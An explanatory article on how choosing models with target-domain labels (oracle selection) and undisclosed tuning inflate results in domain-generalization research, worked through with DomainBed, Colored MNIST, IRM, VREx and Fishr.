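# Tuning on the test domain in out-of-distribution research: oracle selection, undisclosed tuning and how to measure their effect

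## Choosing a model when the test data come from a different source

Out-of-distribution generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to predict accurately on data from a source not used in its training. A model that reads chest X-rays may do well on new patients at the hospitals that supplied its training images, but badly at another hospital with different scanners. Researchers have proposed many training methods to reduce this drop in accuracy. They compare the methods by leaving one source out of training and measuring accuracy on it.

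A research group trains dozens or thousands of versions of a model and reports the accuracy of one, and some papers never describe how the group chose it. If results on the held-back source helped to pick that version, the source was not really unseen, and the reported accuracy can overstate how well the method would do on data from a new source. Choosing a version this way is legitimate when the paper declares the result as an upper bound on what the method could reach. It misleads readers when the paper doesn't disclose it, or when the researchers tuned the competing method without using results from the held-back source.

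### Domains and standard training

A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera location or a style of drawing. The training domains supply labeled examples. Researchers report final accuracy on the target domain, which the method is not supposed to have seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) sets out the strict form of domain generalization, in which a method gets labeled data from several training domains and no data from the target. In a related task, unsupervised domain adaptation, the method also gets unlabeled target data during training.

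The standard way to train is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which looks for the model with the smallest average error over all the training data:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM pools the examples and ignores which domain each one came from, which is fine as long as future data look like the pool. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this fails, using photographs of cows, mostly on green pasture, and camels, mostly in deserts. A network can reach a low average error on these photographs by classifying the background, which the formula above does not penalize, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

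### Many candidates, one reported model

Before training a model, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how large a step each update takes), the batch size and the weight of any extra penalty in the objective. The result also depends on the random seed and on when training stops. Researchers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it trains. Each combination of hyperparameters, seed and checkpoint is a candidate.

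A single study can produce tens of thousands of candidate models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 for DomainBed, their benchmark of seven datasets and fourteen training methods. They drew 20 random settings for every method and every target domain, then repeated the whole study three times. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints alone in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, and saved 51 from each of 540 training runs, for a total of 27,540 candidates.

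A selection rule determines which of these candidate models is reported. In ordinary machine learning, the widely accepted rule is to hold out a random part of the data, called a validation set, and keep the candidate that scores best on it. The validation set has the same distribution as the test data, so a good score on one predicts a good score on the other. When the test data come from a new target domain, researchers can only get such a validation set by taking it from that domain.

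Honest selection uses no data from the target domain. In the most common method, training-domain validation, researchers split each training domain in two (80% and 20% in DomainBed), train candidate models on the larger parts, and pick the one with the highest accuracy on the smaller parts combined. In a second method, leave-one-domain-out validation, they train several times with each candidate group of settings, omitting a different training domain each time, and pick the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains.

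Training-domain validation assumes that the target resembles the training domains, while leaving domains out assumes that the target differs from them roughly as they differ from one another. Leaving domains out has not clearly helped in practice, although its assumption sounds closer to the real problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that training-domain validation did better across multiple datasets and methods. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a hybrid that shortlists the best 16 of 64 candidate settings by training-domain validation, then chooses among the 16 by a leave-one-domain-out score that rewards high and even accuracy. Zaveri fixed the rule before using the two confirmation datasets. Over their 14 target domains, the hybrid beat plain training-domain validation by 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960, but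 did worse on nine of the 14.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the target may be anything, no rule restricted to training-domain data picks the most accurate candidate for every target. If two candidates disagree about some input, one possible target consists only of that input with the label the first candidate predicts, and another consists of the same input with the second candidate's label. The training-domain data are identical in both cases, so the rule makes the same choice in both (or chooses with the same probabilities, if it is random) and cannot be certain of being right both times. Such rules can still be useful because real targets are not arbitrary, but they always depend on some assumption about how the target relates to the training data.

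The same study shows that training-domain accuracy often does little to separate the top checkpoints, even on ordinary image benchmarks. In 391 of the 540 runs, at least two checkpoints came within half a percentage point of the best training-domain accuracy. Liu and colleagues replaced the top scorer with another checkpoint inside that margin whenever the other gave more reliable probabilities. Average target accuracy barely changed, but target accuracy fell by a percentage point or more in 76 runs, so checkpoints with nearly equal training-domain accuracy may still differ on the target domain.

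Oracle selection avoids the problem by picking the candidate with the highest accuracy on labeled data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it in DomainBed as a third rule but call it "not a valid benchmarking methodology", because nobody could apply it to a truly unseen domain. They allow it for methods that do not yet have a valid selection rule of their own, provided that researchers label the results as oracle results and limit their access to the target data.

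### Colored MNIST

A small artificial task shows how much results can differ between oracle selection, which uses test-domain data to choose a model, and selection without those data. Arjovsky and colleagues built the task from MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. They designed it so that a misleading feature predicts the label better than the real one during training, but its correlation with the label reverses at test time.

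1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. Color the image to match the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but use the wrong color with probability $p$.

Only $p$ changes between domains. It is 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the target.

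A rule that uses only color, answering 1 for red and 0 for green, is right whenever the color agrees with the label. This happens 80% of the time in the first training domain and 90% in the second, which averages to 85% with equal numbers of images from each. In the target domain, it happens 10% of the time. A rule that recognizes every digit perfectly and ignores color is right whenever step 2 left the label unchanged, which is 75% of the time in every domain.

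| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Training domains pooled | Target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the pooled training data, a model that combines shape and color cannot be more accurate than one that uses color alone. Shape and color point to different labels on 32.5% of the images. Color is right and shape wrong on 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all images, while shape is right and color wrong on 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. When the two conflict, color is therefore right about 65% of the time. Color is more accurate because it is assigned from the label after the flip, so it carries information about the noise that the digit's shape cannot.

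ERM therefore learns to rely on color. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for color, and showed that the ERM solution always predicts from color and is wrong on 90% of the target. Real networks come close to this. Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy for ERM on the training domains and 17.1% on the target. (The training accuracy exceeds the 85% ceiling for new images, probably because the network memorized some of the noisy training labels.) The same kind of network, given only grayscale images, reached 73.5% on the training domains and 73.0% on the target.

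Suppose that a search has produced one model that relies on color and another that relies on shape. Under training-domain validation, the color model wins with 85% against 75%, and the paper reports its 10% on the target. Oracle selection compares the models on the target instead, so the shape model is chosen and the paper reports 75%. The training was the same in both cases, so the 65-point difference comes entirely from the selection rule.

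Candidates in between do not soften the conflict. Take a model that follows color on a random fraction $q$ of images and shape on the rest. Its expected accuracies, in percent, are

$$\text{training domains: } 75 + 10q \qquad\qquad \text{target: } 75 - 65q$$

For these candidates, each additional point of accuracy on the training domains comes with a 6.5-point drop on the target, so ranking them by training-domain accuracy reverses their order on the target. Holding out one training domain for validation does not help either, because color predicts the label in the same direction in both training domains. A model that uses color still scores 80% on one held-out domain and 90% on the other.

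That agreement between the training domains makes the reversed target so hard, as results for the other possible targets confirm. In the first version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used each of the three domains in turn as the target. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 72.7% when the target was the domain with $p$ = 0.1, 73.2% for $p$ = 0.2, and 10.0% for $p$ = 0.9. In the first two cases, the training data included the reversed domain, which roughly cancelled the predictive value of color and left shape as the better signal. Two of the scores are close to the best achievable and the third is far below chance, but the benchmark's summary table reports their average, 52.0%, which could be mistaken for the score of a model that guesses at random.

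### The IRM penalty and its weight

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to test a method of their own, invariant risk minimization (IRM). It adds a penalty meant to remove features whose relation to the label changes between domains. The practical version, IRMv1, minimizes

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) \;+\; \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

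The sum runs over the training domains $e$. $\Phi$ is the whole network, $R^e(\Phi)$ is its average loss on domain $e$, and $w$ is a multiplier on the network's output, fixed at 1. The gradient measures how quickly the loss on domain $e$ would change if all the outputs were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when the outputs have the right size for that domain, so the penalty is zero only if the outputs have the right size for every training domain.

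A color rule cannot do that, because color is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so its predictions should be less confident in the first. In the two-bit version of the task, with labels coded as −1 and +1 and half the squared error as the loss, the ideal outputs for a color rule are ±0.6 in the first domain and ±0.8 in the second. For a shape rule, they are ±0.5 in both.

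The weight $\lambda$, which a person has to choose, sets how much this mismatch counts and can change which feature IRMv1 favors on the same data. At $\lambda = 0$ the penalty disappears and IRMv1 is exactly ERM. A color rule with compromise outputs of ±0.7 has a loss of 0.51, summed over the two domains, and an unweighted penalty of about 0.01. The shape rule has a loss of 0.75 and no penalty. At $\lambda = 1$ the color rule still has the lower total, 0.52 compared with 0.75. At $\lambda = 100$ its total rises to 1.49, and no other output size brings it below the shape rule's total, so IRMv1 favors shape.

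Making $\lambda$ very large can produce a worse model. Kamath and colleagues altered the two-bit task so that shape was the stronger signal in training, and found that IRMv1 then relied more on color as $\lambda$ grew. At the extreme, it did worse than ERM on a target with the color reversed. When they mimicked the small sampling errors of a finite dataset, the limit of infinite $\lambda$ gave a model that outputs zero for every image. In 2021 they knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

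So researchers search over values of $\lambda$. The first version of DomainBed set $\lambda$ to 100 by default and drew values for its random search from 0.1 to 100,000. It also varied the length of the penalty's warm-up from 1 to 10,000 training steps. ERM has neither setting. A search this wide can produce some candidates that depend on color and others that mostly ignore it, and selection by training-domain accuracy favors those that depend on color, for the reasons in the table above. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used accuracy on the target environment to help pick their published IRM network.

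## Running oracle selection as a declared upper bound

On Colored MNIST, almost any method scores about 10% when models are selected without test-domain data, and that score does not show whether the method ever produced a model that relied on shape. Oracle selection can show this, because it picks such a model if there is one. This helps someone developing a training method, but not a hospital that has to choose a model before it has labeled data of its own.

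Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to select a model with it. They regard a method without a selection procedure as incomplete, and accept oracle results only as a temporary way to evaluate it. They also recommend that researchers label oracle results as such and state a policy that limits access to the target domain. They warn against comparing an oracle result with a baseline tuned without oracle selection.

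### The DomainBed procedure

Take a benchmark with four domains, A, B, C and D, and let D be the target. The oracle procedure in DomainBed runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the data of each domain and split them into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 random hyperparameter settings for the method. Make new draws for every method and every target domain, even for settings that all methods share, such as the learning rate.
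3. Train one model with each setting on the large parts of A, B and C, for the same fixed number of steps.
4. Measure the accuracy of each run's last checkpoint on the small part of D. This is the only query of the target that the run gets.
5. Keep the model with the highest accuracy in step 4 and report its accuracy on the large part of D.
6. Do the same with A, B and C as the target, and average the four results.
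7. Repeat the whole study three times with new settings, new initial weights and new splits. Report the mean and its standard error.

The winner's score on the small part of D tends to be too high, because it is the largest of 20 noisy measurements. The large part was not used to choose the winner, so the score on it is free of that bias. All of the large part is available for scoring, since nobody trains on the target.

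Step 7 repeats the whole procedure, including the random search, so that the error bars include the variation that comes from selection. Some papers leave this variation out because they repeat only the training with different seeds and keep the chosen hyperparameters fixed. With full repeats, one method on a four-domain benchmark needs 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 training runs, and oracle selection queries the target data 240 times, 20 for each choice.

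### Limiting access to the target

Oracle selection needs a limit on queries to the target labels. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that any model parameter can count as a hyperparameter. With unlimited queries, a researcher could therefore search over the network's weights, which amounts to supervised training on the target. The accuracy might be excellent, but it would not measure generalization to a new domain.

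Allowing only one query per setting keeps the search far from that extreme. This limit also rules out early stopping, which here means using target accuracy to choose which checkpoint of a run to keep. If each run saved 50 checkpoints and the researcher could query all of them, a search over 20 settings would make 1,000 queries instead of 20.

Another way to restrict access is to allow any number of queries but supply only a few labeled target examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried this and found the variance unacceptably high. The reason is probably plain sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and the researcher measures it on $n$ examples, the standard error of the measurement is

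$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a model that is right 80% of the time, this is 5.7 percentage points with 50 examples and 1.8 points with 500. Candidates from one search often differ by only a few points, so with 50 examples the choice among them would be close to random. (The first version of the paper also suggested adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it, a technique from work on reusing validation sets.)

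DomainBed's logs include target-domain results that its own query limit excludes. Each saved checkpoint comes with a record of its accuracy on all the domains, including the target. When Facebook's *model_selection.py* applies the oracle rule, it uses only the last record of each run. A researcher who reads the logs during development can see the earlier records, and the stated count of 20 queries is then wrong.

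The ranges set for the random draws in step 2 can also reflect earlier target access that the query count misses. Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, a benchmark of ten time-series datasets modeled on DomainBed, point out that a researcher who already knows which values work well on a target can set a narrow range around them. The random search then finds a good value more easily, and the reported count omits the earlier experiments that revealed it. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues recommend ranges wide enough to cover all the values that might reasonably be useful. A policy on target access should therefore specify where the ranges came from, as well as how many queries the final search made.

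### Which checkpoint to query

When each run is limited to one query, researchers must still choose which checkpoint to evaluate. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues use two forms of oracle selection that differ in this choice. "Test-domain validation" follows the DomainBed rule and uses the last checkpoint. "Oracle train-domain validation" uses the checkpoint from each run that does best on held-out data from the training domains, then chooses among the runs by target accuracy.

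| Selection rule | Checkpoint taken from each run | Basis for choosing among runs | Target queries per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation (honest) | Best on held-out training-domain data | Held-out training-domain data | 0 |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | Last | Target data | 1 |
| Oracle train-domain validation | Best on held-out training-domain data | Target data | 1 |

They use test-domain validation for artificial datasets in which a misleading feature reverses its relation to the label, as color does in Colored MNIST. Networks learn such features quickly, so early in training their accuracy is very high on the training domains and very low on the target. Selecting checkpoints by training-domain accuracy would tend to pick them from this early phase, and the oracle would then have to choose among models that all depend on the misleading feature. Using the last checkpoint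 instead gives a penalty such as IRM's time to take effect.

For real data, such as brain recordings from different machines or sign-language videos of different people, they use oracle train-domain validation. Nobody knows in advance how many steps a setting needs, so they train every model past the point where it starts to overfit. The last checkpoint is then worse than an earlier one on both the training domains and the target, and its low score may only mean that training went on too long.

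Both arguments are sensible, but Gagnon-Audet and colleagues did not run the two oracle rules on the same datasets, so they did not directly measure how much the choice matters. DomainBed applies the last-checkpoint rule to every dataset, with mixed results. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, ERM still reached 53.0% under this rule, compared with 46.1% under honest selection. On DomainNet, described below, the rule seems to have substantially lowered the accuracy of two methods.

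### What the number is an upper bound on

An oracle result is usually called an upper bound, but the guarantee behind that phrase is narrow. Write $C$ for the set of candidates that the researcher queried, $V(c)$ for candidate $c$'s accuracy on the small part of the target, and $R(c)$ for its accuracy on the large part. Oracle selection picks

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} V(c)$$

and reports $R(\hat{c})$. It follows that $V(\hat{c}) \ge V(c)$ for every candidate in $C$, and nothing else follows. The inequality doesn't cover settings that the search never drew or checkpoints that nobody queried. It also concerns $V$, while the paper reports $R$.

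An oracle result estimates the best that one search could reach, and a larger search may reach more. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked this for ERM on PACS, a dataset of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Oracle selection averaged 86.7% with 20 draws and 88.0% with 100, while honest selection went from 85.5% to 85.2%. They conclude that more than 20 draws do not improve their results significantly. That is fair for honest selection, but the oracle result rose by 1.3 points without any change to the training method. Researchers therefore need to report the number of draws with an oracle result, and a baseline with fewer draws is at a disadvantage even under the same selection rule.

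The best candidate in a search can also perform far worse than is possible. Three of the datasets in *WOODS* copy the design of Colored MNIST, with the same percentages. One contains artificial signals with a low-frequency and a high-frequency component, and the other two contain short videos of colored digits.

When selection used no test-domain data, all nine methods that Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tested averaged about 10% accuracy across these datasets. Under test-domain validation, IRM averaged 54.1%. Its search had clearly produced models that relied less on the misleading feature, but selection without test-domain data had hidden this. A rule that used only the stable feature, the counterpart of digit shape, would still score about 21 points higher, at 75%. The 54.1% is not evidence that IRM could not reach 75% with other settings.

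The same results show why the baseline needs oracle selection too. ERM averaged 10.0% under honest selection and 23.7% under oracle selection. If a paper compared IRM's oracle result with ERM's honest one, IRM would appear to lead by 44 points, but its lead is 30 points when both use oracle selection.

An oracle result usually overestimates accuracy on an unseen domain, because the selection used labels that nobody would have for such a domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the result can also be too low, because the limit on queries rules out candidates that might have done better.

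### When the oracle result is lower than the honest one

Honest selection can choose some of the candidates that oracle selection excludes, so an oracle result can be lower than the honest result for the same method and dataset. The clearest case in DomainBed is IRM on DomainNet, an image dataset with six domains. IRM's average accuracy was 33.9% under honest selection and 28.0% under oracle selection, with standard errors of 2.8 and 5.1. The oracle result was lower for all six target domains, and the largest drop was on photographs, from 48.2% to 37.7%.

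The two averages come from the same experiment. For each target domain and repetition, both rules choose among the same 20 training runs, so a bad draw of hyperparameters hurts both. If the averages came from separate experiments, the standard error of their difference would be about 5.8 points, nearly as large as the difference itself, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But that calculation ignores the variation the two rules share.

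A better explanation is that, in the Facebook code, the oracle rule considers only the last checkpoint of each run, while training-domain validation considers the checkpoint of each run with the highest average accuracy on held-out training-domain data. An early checkpoint that training-domain validation can pick may therefore be unavailable to the oracle.

The difference in checkpoints explains nearly all of the drop, provided that the code behind the published tables worked like the current file. The last checkpoint of the honestly chosen run is among the oracle's 20 candidates so, by the inequality above, the oracle's pick must do at least as well as that checkpoint on the small part of the target. If the oracle's pick still does much worse than the honest pick on the large part, either the checkpoints rank differently on the two parts, or the honest pick was an earlier checkpoint that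 was better than the last one. An average DomainNet domain has about 98,000 images, with nearly 20,000 in the small part, so the standard error of an accuracy near 30% is about 0.3 points, far too small to account for the 5.9-point drop. Anyone with the saved records could check this explanation by scoring the honestly chosen runs at their last checkpoints.

The other methods fit this explanation. Of the 14 methods in DomainBed, only IRM and VREx did worse on DomainNet under oracle selection. VREx, which is related to IRM and penalizes differences in average loss between the training domains, fell from 33.6% to 30.1%. The other 12 stayed level or gained up to half a point.

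IRM and VREx are also the only two of the 14 whose searches include a warm-up, a period at the start of training before the penalty gets its full weight. DomainBed draws both the length of the warm-up and the full penalty weight on a logarithmic scale. In about 92% of draws, the warm-up ends before the standard training run of 5,000 steps does, and in half of them the full weight is above 100. The last checkpoint has therefore usually been trained under the full penalty, often a very heavy one, while an earlier checkpoint may come from before the penalty reached its full weight. On DomainNet, where a heavy penalty seems to harm accuracy generally, honest selection can choose that earlier checkpoint, but the oracle rule can only use the last one.

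Smaller reversals can come from sampling noise. On Office-Home, another DomainBed dataset, 10 of the 14 methods scored between 0.1 and 1.3 points lower under oracle selection. An average Office-Home domain has about 3,900 images, so the small part has fewer than 800, and an accuracy near 66% measured on it has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Oracle selection can therefore easily pick a candidate that is slightly worse on the large part. Different checkpoints may also contribute, and the published averages are not enough to separate the two causes.

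A result from *WOODS* does separate them. On LSA64, a set of sign-language videos, IRM scored 45.0% under honest selection and 43.6% under oracle train-domain validation. This form of oracle selection takes the same checkpoint from each run as honest selection does, so the honest pick is always among its candidates. The checkpoint rule therefore cannot explain the drop, and the remaining explanation is noise in the target data. Each LSA64 domain has only 640 videos, so a 20% selection split would contain 128, giving a standard error of 4.4 points at this accuracy.

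Researchers who use the last-checkpoint rule can avoid a reversal like the one on DomainNet by adding the honest pick to the oracle's candidates, which takes only one more target query per search (21 instead of 20). The oracle result can then fall below the honest one only when the two picks rank differently on the two parts of the target, and the standard error formula gives an idea of how large such a discrepancy is likely to be.

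## Colored digits: how tuning on the test environment produced the published gains

The best-known result on Colored MNIST came from an undisclosed form of oracle selection. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues reported that IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on the reversed target, compared with 17.1% for ERM. Kamath and colleagues later explained that the IRM settings were chosen by a random search scored partly on the target, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. Developers of later methods reused the IRM settings, so those methods benefited from the same target labels.

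### The 2019 experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the two training domains and reported the mean and standard deviation of ten runs.

| Training | Accuracy on training domains | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

The drop from the second column to the third roughly measures how much a model relies on color. It is 75 points for the color rule and zero for the shape rule. ERM's drop of 70.3 points matches a model that follows color on about 94% of images, and IRM's drop of 3.9 points matches one that does so on about 5%. These percentages are approximate because networks can memorize some of their training labels, but they indicate that the published IRM networks had mostly stopped using color.

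The paper describes the task, the type of network and the number of runs, but gives no rule for choosing $\lambda$ or the other settings. For their other experiment, on artificial numerical data, Arjovsky and colleagues report that they chose $\lambda$ using one of the three training environments, which is honest selection.

That rule would not have worked on Colored MNIST, which has only two training domains. Holding one out leaves a single domain for training, and IRM needs at least two to identify which features change. With one domain, a color rule's outputs can be scaled to make the penalty zero, so IRM does not favor shape over color.

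Ordinary cross-validation on the training domains would also have failed, because it favors models that rely on color. The paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional students. One suggests using cross-validation to lower the penalty weight when a model has little capacity, so that training falls back to ERM. On Colored MNIST, cross-validation would push models of any capacity toward ERM.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe the target as a "new unseen test environment", and they cite their experiments as evidence that two environments are often enough to find the stable features. The IRM penalty used only two environments, but without a stated rule for choosing the settings, readers cannot tell whether labels from the third were used to choose them. If they were, the whole procedure used three environments, and the result does not show that two are enough.

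### How the search scored its candidates

According to Kamath and colleagues, the IRM settings came from the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and target environments. Write $A_1(c)$ and $A_2(c)$ for candidate $c$'s accuracy on the two training domains, and $A_T(c)$ for its accuracy on the target. The search picked

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; \min\{A_1(c),\, A_2(c),\, A_T(c)\}$$

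This is not quite the oracle selection of DomainBed, which looks only at the target. The ideal accuracies of four simple rules show the difference:

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Target | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 80% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Opposite of color | 20% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Same answer for every image | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

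Selection by target accuracy alone would choose the third rule, which predicts 0 for red and 1 for green. Its 90% accuracy is above the 75% that shape allows, but it ignores the digit's shape entirely. Ranking the rules by their minimum accuracy across all three environments selects the shape rule instead. This precaution is sensible because searches on this task do sometimes produce models that reverse the training relationship between color and label.

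Even with this precaution, the selection depends on the target domain. Without the target column, the color rule has the highest minimum accuracy, at 80% against 75% for shape. A model that follows color on some images and shape on the rest always has its lowest accuracy on the target. Among such models, selecting the highest minimum therefore means selecting the highest target accuracy, and the training domains have no influence on the choice.

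The account by Kamath and colleagues is probably reliable, because they adapted the original code for their own experiments and thank all four IRM authors for discussions. After the IRM paper, two of the four, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, warned against this kind of unequal comparison in the DomainBed paper.

### A rerun without picking a winner

Kamath and colleagues considered the original comparison unfair to ERM, so they reran it without selecting by target performance. They trained networks with each method 100 times, each time drawing new settings at random from the ranges of the original search and splitting the training data differently. They then compared the methods' full distributions of target results.

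IRM did much better than ERM in this comparison but worse than the best possible rule based on shape. Poor settings for ERM are therefore unlikely to explain most of the original gap. With settings drawn from these ranges, the penalty usually reduced the harm from color, and this effect showed up without selecting a lucky run.

Kamath and colleagues did not pick a winning setting within the ranges, but the ranges themselves may reflect some knowledge of the target from earlier experience. After the warm-up, every draw of $\lambda$ was at least 100, a weight at which the penalty already favors shape in the two-bit version of the task. The search therefore excluded the small values at which IRM behaves like ERM, although DomainBed's range includes them.

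They also selected a network for each method without using the target, by taking the one with the lowest training objective. They scored all the IRM networks with the same large weight, $\lambda = 10^6$, because the networks had trained with different weights and their own objectives were not comparable. On the target, the chosen network did notably worse than a model that outputs zero for every image.

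This last result is easy to misread, because it concerns squared error rather than accuracy. With the same labels and loss as in the two-bit task, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5, and the best shape rule has a loss of 0.375. A model that outputs ±1 loses nothing when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, so at accuracy $a$ its loss is

$$2(1-a)$$

This is above 0.5 whenever $a$ is below 75%. A very confident network with 70% accuracy would have a loss of 0.6 and count as worse than the constant, even though it classifies far more images correctly than a coin toss would. The finding shows that selection on the training data chose a network whose outputs were badly wrong on the target, but it does not by itself show that the network's accuracy was below 50%.

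IRM's advantage disappeared when Kamath and colleagues trained networks on their altered task, in which shape is the stronger signal. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while color agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. The target domain again reverses the relationship between color and label. IRM and ERM had about the same target loss, and for each method, selection on the training data chose a network about as good as the constant. When they used a network with separate branches for the grayscale image and the color, IRM was more clearly worse than ERM. IRM's success in the original experiment therefore depended on how often shape and color agreed with the label, as well as on the settings.

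### The winning settings in later methods

The settings from the original search have had a long life. The developers of Fishr, a method from 2022 that makes the variance of the gradients similar across training domains, list them and describe the search as 50 random trials. All of them lie inside the ranges that Kamath and colleagues give:

| Setting | Range of the search | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
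| Units in each hidden layer | 64 to 511 | 390 |
| Weight of the penalty on large parameters | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.00111 |
| Learning rate | 0.00032 to 0.0032 | 0.00049 |
| Step at which $\lambda$ jumps to its full value | 50 to 250 | 190 |
| Full value of $\lambda$ | 100 to 1,000,000 | 91,257 |

Training lasts 501 steps, so the network trains with almost no IRM penalty for a little over a third of them and with a very heavy one for the rest.

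The VREx paper keeps these settings and replaces only the penalty. VREx reached 68.7% on the target, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the paper repeats the published 66.9% for IRM. It also discloses the problem, since its table crosses out results obtained by tuning on the test set and the caption explains why.

Nobody had tuned these settings for VREx, so a larger search cannot explain its lead of 1.8 points over IRM. The lead is also smaller than the 2.5-point standard deviation of the IRM runs. Earlier tuning could have helped VREx against ERM, however, because VREx inherited a penalty weight and a switching step that had already worked on the target for a similar penalty, and ERM uses neither. A researcher who copies settings chosen with target labels can benefit from those labels without looking at them.

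Fishr's developers also kept the settings, and reran the older methods. They tested each network on the colored target images and on grayscale versions of them:

| Method | Training domains | Target | Target in grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| VREx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, feature layers only | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

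The result for IRM is close to the original, so the published figure was not due to luck in its ten runs. More surprisingly, the grayscale column shows that when color was removed, ERM networks recognized shape better than IRM networks, with 71.0% against 66.1%. The ERM networks had learned to tell the digits apart, but gave more weight to color when it was available. IRM did better on the colored target because it ignored color, not because it recognized digits better.

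The network with the highest target score in the table, 73.8%, did 8.2 points better on the target than on the training domains. A network that used only shape would do about equally well on both. By the same rough calculation as before, this one behaves like a model that goes against color on about 11% of images, which helps when the target reverses color but would hurt on most other targets. When Fishr is applied to all weights, the difference is only 1.6 points.

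The developers label the table as using hyperparameters "optimized for IRM". The label is useful because it shows that Fishr had no search of its own. But readers who don't know how the IRM search worked can't tell from the label that the search used target accuracy.

Some researchers reused the settings on versions of the task that nobody had tuned them for. Scripts released in 2021 for a method that infers the training environments use exactly the same values except for $\lambda$, which is 191,257.18613115903 instead of 91,257.18613115903. Because all the digits after the leading 1 match, someone almost certainly copied the number, though the extra 1 could be deliberate or a typing error. The scripts apply these settings to both ERM and IRM at ten levels of label noise, from 0% to 45%, whereas the original search used only the 25% level.

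In the version of the task without label noise, shape, the stable feature, predicts the label perfectly. The Fishr paper kept the old settings for this version and reported target accuracies of 91.8% for ERM, 82.2% for IRM and 95.3% for VREx. It attributes IRM's poor result to a known weakness of the method in this situation. That may be right, but settings tuned for 25% noise could also have contributed. Separating the two explanations would require a new search over IRM's settings on the noise-free task.

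### Why the timing of the penalty needed tuning

Who chose the settings, and how, matters on this task because results depend heavily on when the penalty takes effect. VREx performed best when its developers raised the penalty's weight suddenly after about 100 passes through the data. An exponential schedule did significantly worse, though its accuracy was still above 50%.

They explain this by what happens when the penalty comes too early or too late. If it comes too early, the network has not yet learned any useful features, and the easiest way to satisfy the penalty is to give the same output for every image. If it comes too late, the network has memorized many of the training labels. Its losses are then close to zero in every training domain, so they differ too little for the penalty to have much effect.

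*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, 2022) supports the second part with a theoretical analysis showing that IRM turns into ERM when the network overfits. In the paper's experiments, IRM methods that worked in typical settings became much worse with a slightly larger network or less training data, both of which make memorization easier. Settings that succeed with one network size and amount of data may therefore fail after a small change to either, and the researcher needs some way to notice.

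*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST result, ran into the same difficulty. It tried many settings and reached more than 70% accuracy on the training domains and more than 60% on the target, but training was unstable and depended on the random seed. Too heavy a penalty made the network give the same output for every image, which kept accuracy at 50% everywhere, while too light a penalty made it behave like ERM, with over 80% in training and about 10% on the target. Starting without a penalty and gradually raising its weight helped most.

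The programmer stopped each run once accuracy was acceptable in all environments, including the test set. In notes on the code, the programmer wrote that this "is not good practice" but that they could not find a principled way to decide when to stop from the training environments alone. They wrote this separate project before finding the original code, yet arrived at nearly the same criterion as the original search, which was good accuracy in every environment, including the target. The task seems to lead people to this solution because they cannot tell from training accuracy when they have succeeded.

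VREx's developers proposed a rule for when to raise the penalty that needs no target data. A researcher would raise it at the first signs of overfitting on the training domains. Their training curves fit this idea, but they had formed it by watching runs on Colored MNIST, so they point out that it needs a test on a different task. The design of such a rule can depend on the target data even if applying it requires only training data.

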